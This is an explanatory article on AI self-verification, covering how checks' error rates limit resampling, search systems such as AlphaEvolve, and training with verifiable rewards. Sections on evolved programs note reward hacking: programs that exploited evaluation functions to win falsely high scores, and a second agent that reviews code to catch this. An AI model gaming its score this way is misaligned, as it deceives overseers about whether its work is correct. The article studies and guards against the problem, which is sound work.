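# Whether AI systems can verify their own solutions, and how checkability shapes the pace of AI progress

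## What it means for an AI system to check its own solution

Self-verification means that an AI system checks whether a solution it has produced is correct. These systems are mostly large language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text and can then write prose, computer code and mathematical arguments. Such a model can produce a wrong answer as fluently as a right one, so the value of its work depends on having a way to tell them apart. If there is a reliable way, the system can keep trying until it succeeds, and its developers can train it on the successful attempts.

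A model is the *solver* when it produces candidate solutions. A *check*, or verifier, is any procedure that accepts, rejects or scores a candidate. It may be a program, a measurement, a person or a model, including the model that wrote the candidate.

### The loop of proposing and checking

Most methods in this field are versions of one loop. The solver proposes a candidate solution and a checker examines it. The system then accepts the candidate, revises it, tries a new one, or gives up.

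In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) tested a simple form of self-checking with GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. One of their puzzles was the Game of 24, where the solver must combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Their program sent GPT-4 the puzzle, then asked it in a separate query whether its answer was right. If GPT-4 approved the answer, the program returned it. Otherwise the program added the criticism to a record of all earlier attempts and asked GPT-4 to try again, for up to 15 rounds. In another version, conventional software checked the answer instead and reported, for instance, that the expression came to 12. In a further version, GPT-4 received no criticism, only the original question again, until the software accepted an answer.

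Newer systems run the same loop for much longer. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five models on 68 open problems from the collection associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Each model had to prove or disprove a conjecture in the proof assistant Lean, which checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. The model could write, test and rewrite its proof until it settled the conjecture or reached a limit of $300 or 72 hours of working time. GPT-6 Astra settled 3% of the problems, and the other four models settled none.

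### Three senses of "verifying its own solution"

The loop leaves open who or what does the checking, and people use the same phrase for three different things.

In an *unaided self-check*, the model judges its answer by its own reasoning, with no tool, answer key or outside judge. GPT-4's second query in the Game of 24 is an example. Such checking also happens within a single answer. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of answers from the Qwen3 models and 73% from the DeepSeek models, against 1–2% for the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. These phrases show that a model appeared to check its work, but not that it caught its errors.

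An *external check* gives a verdict that does not come from the solver's judgment, even if the solver starts the check and reads the result. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (2026) describes EinsteinArena, a platform on which AI agents work on mathematical problems. Each problem has a Python program that scores submissions. Agents can run the program themselves as often as they like and submit only when they have a credible improvement. They are checking their own work in the everyday sense, but the check is external because the program determines the score.

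The phrase can also mean *predicting a test*, in which the model states what an external check would show without running it. This is close to an unaided self-check, but the model is predicting the check's result rather than judging whether the solution is correct. If a program is wrong but passes all its tests, the right prediction is a pass, even though an accurate judgment of correctness would reject the program.

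Different claims about AI depend on different kinds of checking. An external check is enough for a system to search until it succeeds, or to learn from its successes, even if the model can't recognize its own mistakes. Only unaided self-checks can show whether it recognizes them. A model that reaches a Lean-approved proof after fifty rejected attempts, for example, has not shown whether it could have picked out the correct one by reading. That ability matters most to chat users who have no way to test the reply. For AI to spare researchers slow or expensive experiments, it must predict the results accurately, and the evidence for this has to come from comparing its forecasts with the results of tests that somebody actually ran.

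Checks often combine external results with the model's own judgment. *LLM verification* (2025) recommends asking a model to write a Lean proof or a set of unit tests, and then to run them. (Unit tests are small programs that run code on chosen inputs and compare the output with the expected one.) The result of each test comes from outside the model, but the model chose what to test. If it misread the task, it may repeat the same mistake in the program and the tests. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic checks, cites one in which language models wrote extra tests to repair weak test suites. Those tests were defective 61.9% of the time, rejecting even the reference solution.

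### Counting a check's errors

A check can reject a correct solution or accept a wrong one, and the two errors have different consequences. The *true positive rate* is the share of correct solutions that the check accepts, and the *false positive rate* is the share of wrong solutions that it accepts. *Precision* is the share of accepted solutions that are correct, which is what matters to someone who sees only those solutions.

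The table gives counts for three unaided self-checks. Two come from Stechly and colleagues' work with GPT-4. In graph colouring, the solver must colour the points of a network so that no two connected points share a colour. The third comes from *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction* (2025), where a system built on Llama 3.1 70B judged its own answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style mathematics problems.

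| Task | Correct: accepted | Correct: rejected | Wrong: accepted | Wrong: rejected | Correct before the check | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 816 | 213 | 320 | 2,751 | 25.1% | 71.8% |
| Graph colouring | 5 | 113 | 25 | 357 | 23.6% | 16.7% |
| MATH-500 | 385 | 0 | 100 | 15 | 77.0% | 79.4% |

In the Game of 24, GPT-4 accepted 79.3% of the correct answers and 10.4% of the wrong ones, so correct answers made up a much larger share of what it accepted than of the original pool. On MATH-500, the Llama system's check was nearly useless because it accepted 87% of the wrong answers along with 100% of the correct ones.

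Graph colouring shows why the overall accuracy of a check can mislead. GPT-4's verdicts were right 72.4% of the time, but rejecting every colouring would have been right 76.4% of the time. The few colourings it accepted were less likely to be correct than ones drawn at random from the pool. GPT-4 solved 16% of the colouring problems in a single attempt, but only 2% when it checked its own answers and tried again, because it kept rejecting correct colourings. When an external program checked the answers instead and returned only a yes or no, GPT-4 solved 38%.

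Precision depends on the solver as well as the check. If the solver is right a share $a$ of the time, and the check has true positive rate $t$ and false positive rate $f$, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{a\,t}{a\,t + (1-a)\,f}.$$

Lu and colleagues point out that if a solver keeps producing candidates until the check accepts one, its accuracy in the long run will equal this precision. They call precision minus the solver's accuracy without the check the *verifier gain*, which is the most that resampling until acceptance can add. The table's figures give a gain of about 47 percentage points in the Game of 24, 2 on MATH-500 and minus 7 in graph colouring.

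The formula implies that precision falls as problems get harder, even if the check's error rates stay the same. GPT-4 solved only 5% of the harder Game of 24 puzzles at the first attempt. If its check kept the same error rates on those puzzles, precision would fall from 72% to about 29%. On a problem where one attempt in a thousand succeeds, even if a check accepted every correct answer and only 1% of wrong ones, only about 9% of the answers it accepted would be correct. Checks are most needed when correct answers are rare, but they must then have an extremely low false positive rate.

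All of these rates depend on what "correct" means. Gupta and Joshi note that a right final answer reached through faulty steps is a true positive if only the answer matters, but a false positive if the aim is valid reasoning.

### Kinds of check

External checks differ greatly in their speed, their cost and the errors they miss. The table orders the main kinds roughly from fastest to slowest.

| Kind of check | Time for one candidate | Main cost | Typical error |
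|---|---|---|---|
| Test suite | Seconds to hours | Writing the tests | Accepts code that fails on untested inputs |
| Formal proof | Seconds to hours | Putting the claim and the argument into a formal language | Accepts a proof of a statement that differs from the intended one |
| Simulation | Seconds to days | Building and running a model of the physical system | Accepts designs that work only in the simulator |
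| Expert opinion | Hours to months | Skilled labour, again for each candidate | Overlooks mistakes; experts disagree |
| Experiment | Hours to years | Equipment, materials, people | Measurement error and chance results |

Ranking checks by how rarely they err gives a different order, with formal proof first by a wide margin. In Adamczewski and Bloom's set-up, a separate program rebuilds each submitted proof from scratch, confirms that it proves exactly the stated conjecture, and rejects any extra assumption. We still have to trust a small amount of software and the formal statement, which a person has to compare with the original problem. For claims about the physical world, a careful experiment probably comes next, since it measures the thing in question instead of a stand-in for it.

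Test suites rank lower in reliability than their speed might suggest. When researchers made the tests for HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, 80 times larger, models' measured success rates fell by as much as 28.9%, according to Gupta and Joshi. Any ranking of checks by type is only approximate, however. According to the same survey, whether a check tends to accept wrong solutions or reject correct ones depends more on what exactly it tests and who built it than on its type.

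Expert opinion is slow and fallible, but experts can judge things that no program in the table can. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining the argument and its importance. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a project in which an AI system screened answers to 700 Erdős conjectures listed as open, and human experts then evaluated what was left. Thirteen conjectures turned out to have answers, of which five seemed to be new and eight were already in the literature. A proof checker cannot separate those two groups, because it tests only whether a proof is correct.

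Such judgment takes a lot of work. In the second round of First Proof, a test of AI on unpublished research problems, 30 referees reviewed 39 submissions, with two or three referees for each. Adamczewski and Bloom observe that the organisers must repeat this effort for every new system, whereas a formal statement can be written once and used for all of them.

### Asymmetry of verification

A check is most useful when it takes much less work than finding the solution did. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei uses the term *asymmetry of verification* to describe how some tasks are much easier to verify than to solve. He also proposes a "verifier's law", under which the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train AI to do it. In Sudoku, one of Wei's examples, filling the grid takes many trials, while checking a full grid takes one pass over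 its rows, columns and boxes.

The logic problem 3-SAT allows an exact count. A 3-SAT formula is made up of clauses, each containing three literals. A literal is a true-or-false variable or its negation, so one clause might read "$x_1$ or not $x_7$ or $x_{32}$". An assignment of true or false to every variable satisfies the formula if each clause contains at least one true literal. The benchmark collection *Uniform Random-3-SAT* includes a thousand satisfiable formulas, each with 100 variables and 430 clauses. This ratio of clauses to variables is close to the point where random formulas are hardest for solving programs.

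A program checks a proposed assignment by looking up the literals in each clause, at most 3 × 430 = 1,290 in total. There are $2^{100}$, or about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$, possible assignments. A computer that tried a billion every second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all.

That contrast overstates the asymmetry, because 3-SAT can be solved without trying every assignment. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes a 1985 method that reduces the worst case for 100 variables to the order of $10^{21}$ steps, multiplied by the length of the formula. Practical solvers do far better on formulas of this size, and a complete solver was used to sort the benchmark's random formulas into satisfiable and unsatisfiable. Checking still takes much less computation than solving, but by a smaller factor than the number of assignments suggests.

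The asymmetry also holds for only one of the two possible answers. A satisfying assignment immediately shows that a formula has a solution, but showing that it has none requires a proof that may be very long. Benchmarks that ask a model to construct a mathematical object, and then use a program to test it, have the same weakness. Adamczewski and Bloom report that the makers of one such benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, expect 10–40% of their problems to have no solution of the required form. A larger limitation is that most open problems in mathematics require a proof of a general statement, so there is no object to test.

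Other tasks are as hard, or nearly as hard, to check as to solve. Wei's example is adding two 900-digit numbers, where the obvious way to check the sum is to do the addition again. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) adds two examples from office work. To be sure that a translation is right, a person more or less has to translate the passage. To confirm a figure that a model pulled from one table among a million PDF files, a person has to open the file, find the table and read the number.

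Checking a solution is sometimes harder than producing it. Wei gives the example of a diet of bison and broccoli, which takes seconds to propose, but it would take years to learn whether it benefits a general population. Fact-checking every statement in an essay can also take longer than writing it. An AI system that produces a thousand dietary hypotheses in an afternoon therefore doesn't bring anyone much closer to a good diet unless it also has some way of choosing which few to test.

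Even the favourable examples depend on what counts as a solution. Wei observes that a team of engineers needs years to build a website like Instagram, while any layperson can quickly see whether it works. A layperson can see whether photographs load, but checking whether the site stores passwords safely takes much more work.

### Preparing a check in advance

Someone can often make a task's solutions easy to check by doing the hard part beforehand. The simplest example is writing an answer key. *Rethinking Verifiability* calls the key "privileged information" and argues that without it, checking the short final answer to a competition problem is almost as hard as deriving the answer. With the key, a program only has to compare two expressions. Test cases likewise make solutions to programming exercises easy to check.

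A second technique is to build the problem backwards from its solution. *RLVE* (2025), which describes a collection of automatically generated training tasks, makes Sudoku puzzles by filling in a complete grid and then hiding some of the cells, so the generator never has to solve a puzzle. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives a more extreme example, in which someone multiplies two 1,000-digit prime numbers, publishes the product and asks for the primes. Finding the primes is practically impossible, but checking an answer takes only one multiplication. Building a problem from its solution can change how hard it is, however. The notes to *Uniform Random-3-SAT* explain that formulas built around an assignment chosen in advance tend to be easier for one common type of solving program than formulas generated without one.

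Prepared checks also have errors. "1/2" and "0.5" are the same number, but a program that compares text will treat them as different. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of widely used answer-matching software accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the key. Unsolved problems have no answer key, so someone has to write a formal statement or a special checking program instead. This takes skill and can go wrong. In July 2026, the makers of FrontierMath: Open Problems removed two problems because their checking programs could not recognise correct solutions reliably enough.

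Interpreting results on AI depends partly on whether the problems have answer keys. A model may train on thousands of exercises with keys and then be given a question that nobody has answered. The task can have the same form, but there is no longer an easy way to check the solution.

### What P versus NP does not show

People often cite an open question in computer science, whether P equals NP, to support the idea that checking is easier than solving. P is the class of problems that some program can solve in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class for which a program can check a proposed solution that quickly. 3-SAT belongs to NP, and it also belongs to P if and only if P equals NP. Most computer scientists think the two classes differ.

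If P and NP differ, no program solves every 3-SAT formula in polynomial time. This result concerns worst cases as formulas grow without limit, and it leaves open how hard a particular formula of 100 variables is. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 changes nothing at that size either. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's new algorithm amounts to exhaustive search below $2^{131071}$ variables. A difference between P and NP also couldn't show that checking is easy in general, because NP contains only problems whose solutions can be checked quickly, and the diet is not one of them.

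The inference from problems to models is weaker still. *Asking LLMs to Verify First is Almost Free Lunch* (2025) makes it openly, assuming that a language model verifies more easily than it solves because most people believe P ≠ NP and models are aligned with most people. But a belief about the best possible programs doesn't show how skilled a particular model is, and that model may fail at a very simple check. Graph colouring is among the hardest problems in NP, and checking a colouring takes a single pass over the graph's connections, yet GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings. Stechly and colleagues argue that a problem's complexity should be irrelevant to a model to the extent that the model retrieves approximate matches from its training data instead of computing.

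Across the models that Lu and colleagues tested, checking brought larger gains on 3-SAT, Sudoku and school mathematics than on factual recall, where a model needs the same knowledge to check an answer as to give it. The structure of a task evidently has some effect on what a model can verify. But most of that benefit appeared when a model checked work from a different model family, and very little when it checked its own.

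## Searching with a check, and deciding when to stop

With a reliable check, a system that rarely succeeds can still solve a problem by trying many times. Suppose that each attempt is correct with probability $a$, independently of the others, and that a perfect check accepts every correct answer and no wrong one. All $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-a)^k$, so the probability that at least one succeeds, known as *pass@k*, is

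$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-a)^k.$$

If $a$ is 2%, the probability that at least one of 100 attempts is correct is $1-0.98^{100}$, or about 87%. Without a check, the 100 attempts are no more useful than one, because an answer picked from them at random still has only a 2% chance of being correct.

### How far repeated attempts go

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave models up to 10,000 attempts at each problem. One of their tests was SWE-bench Lite, in which a model tries to fix reported issues in real open-source software and each project's own tests check the result. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best system of the time solved 43% with one. Repeated attempts could also be cheaper than using a better model. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% for $10.80 in total, whereas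 single attempts with GPT-4o solved 24% for $39.

These gains are large, but much smaller than the formula predicts. On a set of competitive programming problems, Google's small Gemma-2B model solved 0.02% with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. If every problem had the same 0.02% success rate, 10,000 attempts would have solved 86%. The formula fails because problems differ in difficulty, and extra attempts don't help with those the model cannot solve. If the model in the first example had a 4% success rate on half its problems and 0% on the rest, its average would still be 2%, but 100 attempts at each would solve only 49% of all the problems.

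Repeated attempts also require a way to pick out the correct answer. Using the answer key to a sample from MATH, a set of competition-style problems, Brown and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct answer to 82.9% of problems in 100 attempts and to 98.4% in 10,000. When they chose answers without the key, by majority vote or with a separate model trained to score answers, the best result rose only from 40.5% to 41.4% over the same range. A majority vote can't pick out a correct answer that appears once in a thousand attempts, but a model's own judgment sometimes can. *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025) describes a competition problem on which Gemini 1.5 Pro gave 200 answers. Only one was correct and 124 were the same wrong number, but the model then scored the correct answer highest.

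The same tests selected and graded the SWE-bench answers. The figure is therefore the share of problems for which at least one attempt passed the tests, and a wrong fix that passed would count as a success. Brown and colleagues also found that 11.3% of the problems had unreliable tests, which could pass the same code on one run and fail it on another.

### When the check makes mistakes

If the check sometimes accepts wrong answers, the probability that the answer ending the search is right equals the check's precision, which is the share of accepted answers that are correct. Precision doesn't depend on the number of attempts, so allowing more attempts makes the system more likely to end up with an accepted answer but doesn't make that answer more likely to be right.

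With $t$ and $f$ again standing for the true and false positive rates, the formula is easier to use in terms of odds:

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}}=\frac{a}{1-a}\times\frac{t}{f}.$$

A check that accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones multiplies the odds that an accepted answer is right by 4.5, whatever the problem. This helps a lot when the solver is often right but very little when it is almost always wrong, as the calculations below show. Verifier gain is the difference between the first two columns.

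| Solver's accuracy | Precision of accepted answers | Verifier gain (percentage points) | Average attempts until acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 95% | 15 | 1.3 |
| 30% | 66% | 36 | 2.4 |
| 2% | 8% | 6 | 4.7 |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.3 | 5.0 |

In the last row, the solver needs 1,000 attempts on average to produce a correct answer, but the search usually ends long before that because the check accepts a wrong one. For the solver that is right 2% of the time, reaching 90% precision would require a check that accepts only about 0.2% of wrong answers, a hundredth of the present rate. A second check with the same error rates would raise precision from 8% to 29%, but only if its mistakes were independent of the first check's, so running the same tests again would not help.

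Lu and colleagues tested whether verifier gain predicts the results of an actual search. They paired 12 models as solvers with the same 12 as checkers, and let each solver try until the checker accepted an answer, up to ten times. If the checker accepted none, they kept the last attempt. The measured improvements followed the predicted ones, and did so more closely with ten attempts than with three. This is expected, because the prediction assumes unlimited attempts.

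Gain can still be an overestimate when a set mixes easy and hard problems. Suppose a solver is right 58% of the time on half the problems and 2% on the other half, for an average of 30%. With the check from the table, 66% of the answers accepted on a first attempt are correct, but most of those answers are to easy problems. If the system keeps trying until it has an accepted answer to every problem, it gets 86% of the easy half and 8% of the hard half right, for an average of 47%.

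Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this ceiling on two sets of short programming exercises. They used each set's original tests as the check, and a much larger set of tests to determine which accepted programs were correct. One program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also cut off their decimals. It passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

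Accepted programs from weaker models were wrong more often. For some models, even unlimited attempts could not match the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues suggest that weaker models understand the tasks less well and so write more fragile code. That may be true, but the precision formula predicts much of the same pattern even if weaker models' mistakes are no harder to catch, because those models make more of them.

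### When to give up

Even with a perfect check, somebody has to decide when to stop paying for failures. This depends on how likely the next attempt is to succeed, which nobody knows in advance. A simple starting assumption is that every success rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely. A solver with success rate $a$ fails $n$ times in a row with probability $(1-a)^n$, so a run of failures makes low rates more plausible. After $n$ failures, the expected success rate is

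$$\frac{\int_0^1 a(1-a)^n\,da}{\int_0^1 (1-a)^n\,da}=\frac{1/[(n+1)(n+2)]}{1/(n+1)}=\frac{1}{n+2}.$$

This is a case of Laplace's rule of succession. If a solution is worth $V$ and one attempt costs $c$, another attempt after $n$ failures is worth making only while $V/(n+2)$ is greater than $c$. An attempt that isn't worth its cost now won't become worthwhile after another failure, since each failure lowers the estimated chance of success. For a solution worth 1,000 times the cost of an attempt, this means stopping after 998 failures.

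That number depends heavily on the starting assumption. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the solver cannot solve the problem, and that otherwise, as before, every success rate is equally likely. The expected success rate after $n$ failures is then $1/(n+2)^2$, and the same person should stop after 30 failures instead of 998. The more pessimistic assumption is usually better for an open problem, which may be beyond the solver or have no solution of the required form. Both calculations assume a fixed success rate, so more attempts may be worthwhile if the solver learns from its failures.

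An unreliable check makes it much harder to know when to give up. If a solver never gets a problem right and is paired with the check that accepts 20% of wrong answers, the chance of 20 rejections in a row is about 1%. A hopeless search will therefore nearly always end in an apparent success, and the user will rarely see the long run of failures that would justify quitting. Rejections can also mislead. In the graph-colouring experiment, GPT-4 rejected correct colourings slightly more often than wrong ones, so a rejection was, if anything, weak evidence that the colouring was right.

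If accepting a wrong answer does damage worth $L$, another attempt is worthwhile only if

$$atV-(1-a)fL>c.$$

With the same check, when attempts are free and a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, even one attempt is worthwhile only if the solver's accuracy is above 18%.

Stroebl and colleagues calculated the best limit on attempts for several models from 2024. They gave each correct program a value of 1 and varied the penalty for accepting a wrong one, while treating computation as free. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted, and at high enough penalties it was zero.

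The reason is that the solver gets most easy tasks right in the first few attempts, so the tasks still unsolved are mainly hard ones. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with figures for Llama 3.1 8B. About 58% of tasks were easy, with a success rate of 87%, and the rest were hard, with a success rate of 13%. The tests accepted every correct program and a quarter of wrong ones. Given these figures, one rejection lowers the chance that a task is easy from 58% to 17%. A program accepted on the first attempt is correct 84% of the time, but this falls to 58% on the second attempt and 42% on the third. If accepting a wrong program does as much harm as accepting a correct one does good, a third attempt does more harm than good on average, even if it takes no compute.

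These limits apply to old models on short exercises, and would differ for a stronger solver or more thorough tests. Later work has not removed the ceiling, because any check that accepts some wrong answers mathematically imposes one. But resampling is the crudest way to use a check, since new attempts don't use any information from the rejected ones.

### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, uses an automatic score to guide each new attempt. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe how it works. The user writes a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and supplies an evaluation function that runs a candidate program and returns one or more scores. AlphaEvolve then repeats these steps:

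1. It takes a parent program from a database of earlier attempts, plus a few others as inspiration.
2. It puts these programs into a prompt, with their scores and any background material from the user.
3. A language model proposes changes to the parent. The original version used a fast Gemini model to produce many ideas and a more capable one to produce occasional better ones.
4. The evaluation function runs and scores the new program. Users can put small, cheap tests first, so that only promising programs go on to the expensive ones.
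5. AlphaEvolve adds the program and its scores to the database, which preserves a variety of approaches as well as the highest scorers.

A score is more useful here than a verdict of right or wrong, because it shows which of two failures came closer. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of arranging cylinders so that they all touch one another. Scoring each arrangement by the distances between cylinders worked better and faster than counting how many touched, because small movements in the right direction improved the score.

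For most of their 67 problems, Georgiev and colleagues had AlphaEvolve write programs that searched for a mathematical object instead of programs that produced one directly. Each program had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far. A single call to the language model is slow and takes a lot of compute, but the resulting program could try millions of candidates by itself. This is only possible when checking each candidate takes very little compute.

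AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices (square tables of numbers) that uses 48 multiplications of individual complex numbers. A method Volker Strassen published in 1969 needs 49 when applied twice. AlphaEvolve's evaluation function rounded the numbers that define each candidate method to whole or half values, which ruled out methods that were only approximately right. Across more than 50 other mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%.

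AlphaEvolve also improved the way Google assigns computing jobs to machines in its data centres, using scores from a simulator that replayed past workloads. A rule that wins thousands of comparisons in a simulator may win partly because of the simulator's errors or peculiarities of the past data. Google's engineers therefore tested the winning rule on recent workloads that AlphaEvolve had not used, and measured its effect again after deployment. These checks gave stronger evidence than the score that guided the search. On average, the rule recovered otherwise unusable capacity equal to 0.7% of Google's computing resources.

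An open-ended score doesn't show when a search has finished. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for small Nikodym sets, which are sets of points in a finite geometry that, for every point, contain nearly all of some line through it. In a plane of $q^2$ points, AlphaEvolve at first found sets that left out a number of points on the order of $q\log q$. The researchers then ran it again, telling it that sets could leave out about $q^{3/2}$ points, which is far more when $q$ is large. AlphaEvolve soon found sets that left out close to that many, and eventually several that reached it. The scores from the first search had not shown that it had stalled well short of the best known answer.

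Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve is good at finding constructions that are within reach of current mathematics but that nobody has had time to find, and that it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new idea. It also does poorly when the score does not improve gradually on the way to a solution. Novikov and colleagues describe a broader limit, which is that tasks requiring experiments by hand are out of scope because they can't be scored automatically.

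Researchers disagree about how much the evolutionary part contributes. Novikov and colleagues found that performance on two mathematical tasks dropped when they gave the model the same starting program every time instead of its earlier successes. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) argues, as its title indicates, that simpler methods can do about as well.

Other groups have built open versions of the method, and one, *CodeEvolve* (2025), matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. Google has applied the original much more widely. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), the system produced quantum circuits with a tenth of the error of earlier designs. It also improved a neural network that plans the flow of electricity through a grid, so that the network found a workable solution in over 88% of cases, up from 14%. In *AgentDiscover*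 (2026), a coding agent directs the whole search, including choosing which earlier attempts to build on.

### Errors in the score

Wrongly accepting a solution does more damage in this kind of search than in simple resampling, because later attempts build on it. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that one program with a falsely high score can become the parent of most later programs, which makes the rest of the search meaningless.

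*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a search for rules that choose which parts of a text's stored record a language model should keep when memory is limited. Two evolved programs scored well because they returned the full list of items in a different order, instead of a short list within the memory limit, and the evaluation function didn't check the length. The researchers added that check, corrected both programs and reran the tests.

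Such errors are common. Georgiev and colleagues ran into them when their evaluation functions tested only a limited number of points for a condition that had to hold everywhere. In *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), which also used AlphaEvolve for mathematics, an apparently perfect score turned out to come from weak tests or a scoring fault. *AgentDiscover* found that programs could exploit several evaluation functions used in earlier research, so some published scores may be too high.

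One remedy is a second check of a different kind. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* describes a system in which a separate AI agent reads the code of each program that passes evaluation. Programs that seem to exploit the scoring can't be used as parents for new ones. The agent can also make mistakes, but they should differ from those of a scoring program that looks only at results. For claims about infinitely many cases, the second check can be a proof. Georgiev and colleagues scored one set of constructions on many prime numbers. They then used other AI systems to prove that a three-dimensional construction worked for all primes of a certain type and to verify the proof in Lean. The proofs for four and five dimensions were too hard for the system that wrote the Lean versions, so the mathematicians checked them by hand.

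Writing a good score can take much longer than running the search. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed only a few hours to set up a problem, but they were working on mathematical questions with precise definitions. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts use AlphaEvolve, found that the experts spent many months discovering constraints they had not thought to state and adjusting the scores until the system produced valid solutions.

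## Training on checked answers

The searches described so far leave the model unchanged. Developers can also use a check to train the model, so that it answers correctly more often on the first attempt. The main method is *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), in which an automatic check of the result determines the reward. RLVR requires problems and a way to check the answers, such as an answer key or a test suite, but no worked solutions.

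### How RLVR works

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, describe one round of the most common version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO):

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, often eight.
2. The check gives each answer a reward, usually 1 if it accepts the answer and 0 if it doesn't.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's *advantage*.
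4. The program adjusts the model to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

For an answer with reward $r_i$, in a group with mean reward $\bar r$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the advantage is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma}.$$

Suppose two of the eight answers are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25\times0.75}$, or 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. The table gives the same calculation for other groups.

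| Correct answers out of 8 | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

A single success among seven failures has a large effect, but if all eight answers fail or all eight succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. (Programs add a tiny number to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.) If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance that a group contains both outcomes is $1-p^8-(1-p)^8$. This is 99% when $p$ is 0.5, but only about 8% when $p$ is 0.01 and 0.8% when it is 0.001, so most of the compute used on very hard problems is wasted.

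Problems that suit a model at the start of training can soon become too easy. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a math model from Alibaba, on the same problems 20 times. The share of problems it solved in at least seven of eight attempts rose from 16% to 64%. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, instead chose new training problems in each of three rounds, based on how many attempts the current model needed to solve them.

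The reward normally depends only on the answer, so a model isn't rewarded for recognising that its answer is wrong. *FABSVer* (Pan, Bao and colleagues, 2026) notes that RLVR-trained models often judge their own wrong solutions to be correct.

### Errors in the reward

An imperfect check does less damage here than in a search, provided that its errors are random. Let $t$ and $f$ again be the check's true and false positive rates, and suppose that nothing about an answer except its correctness affects the verdict. A correct answer then earns an average reward of $t$ and a wrong one earns $f$. Subtracting the group's mean lowers both by the same amount, so the difference between them is still

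$$t-f.$$

Dividing by the standard deviation changes the size of this difference but not its sign. Rad and colleagues show that training should therefore improve the model if $t-f$ is positive, have no systematic effect if it is zero, and make the model worse if it is negative.

The last section described a check that accepted 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. It was nearly useless for a search with a solver that was right 2% of the time, but it could still train that solver, because it would reward correct answers more often than wrong ones. GPT-4's check on graph colourings accepted 4.2% of correct answers and 6.5% of wrong ones, so training on its verdicts would push the model slightly towards wrong answers if the errors were random.

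Experiments with artificial noise mostly agree with the formula. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that reversed the rewards on 40% of the training questions. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were right. When half the rewards were reversed, it learned nothing. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, which the formula does not predict. In a programming experiment, false positives also did more harm than false negatives, even when $t-f$ was the same.

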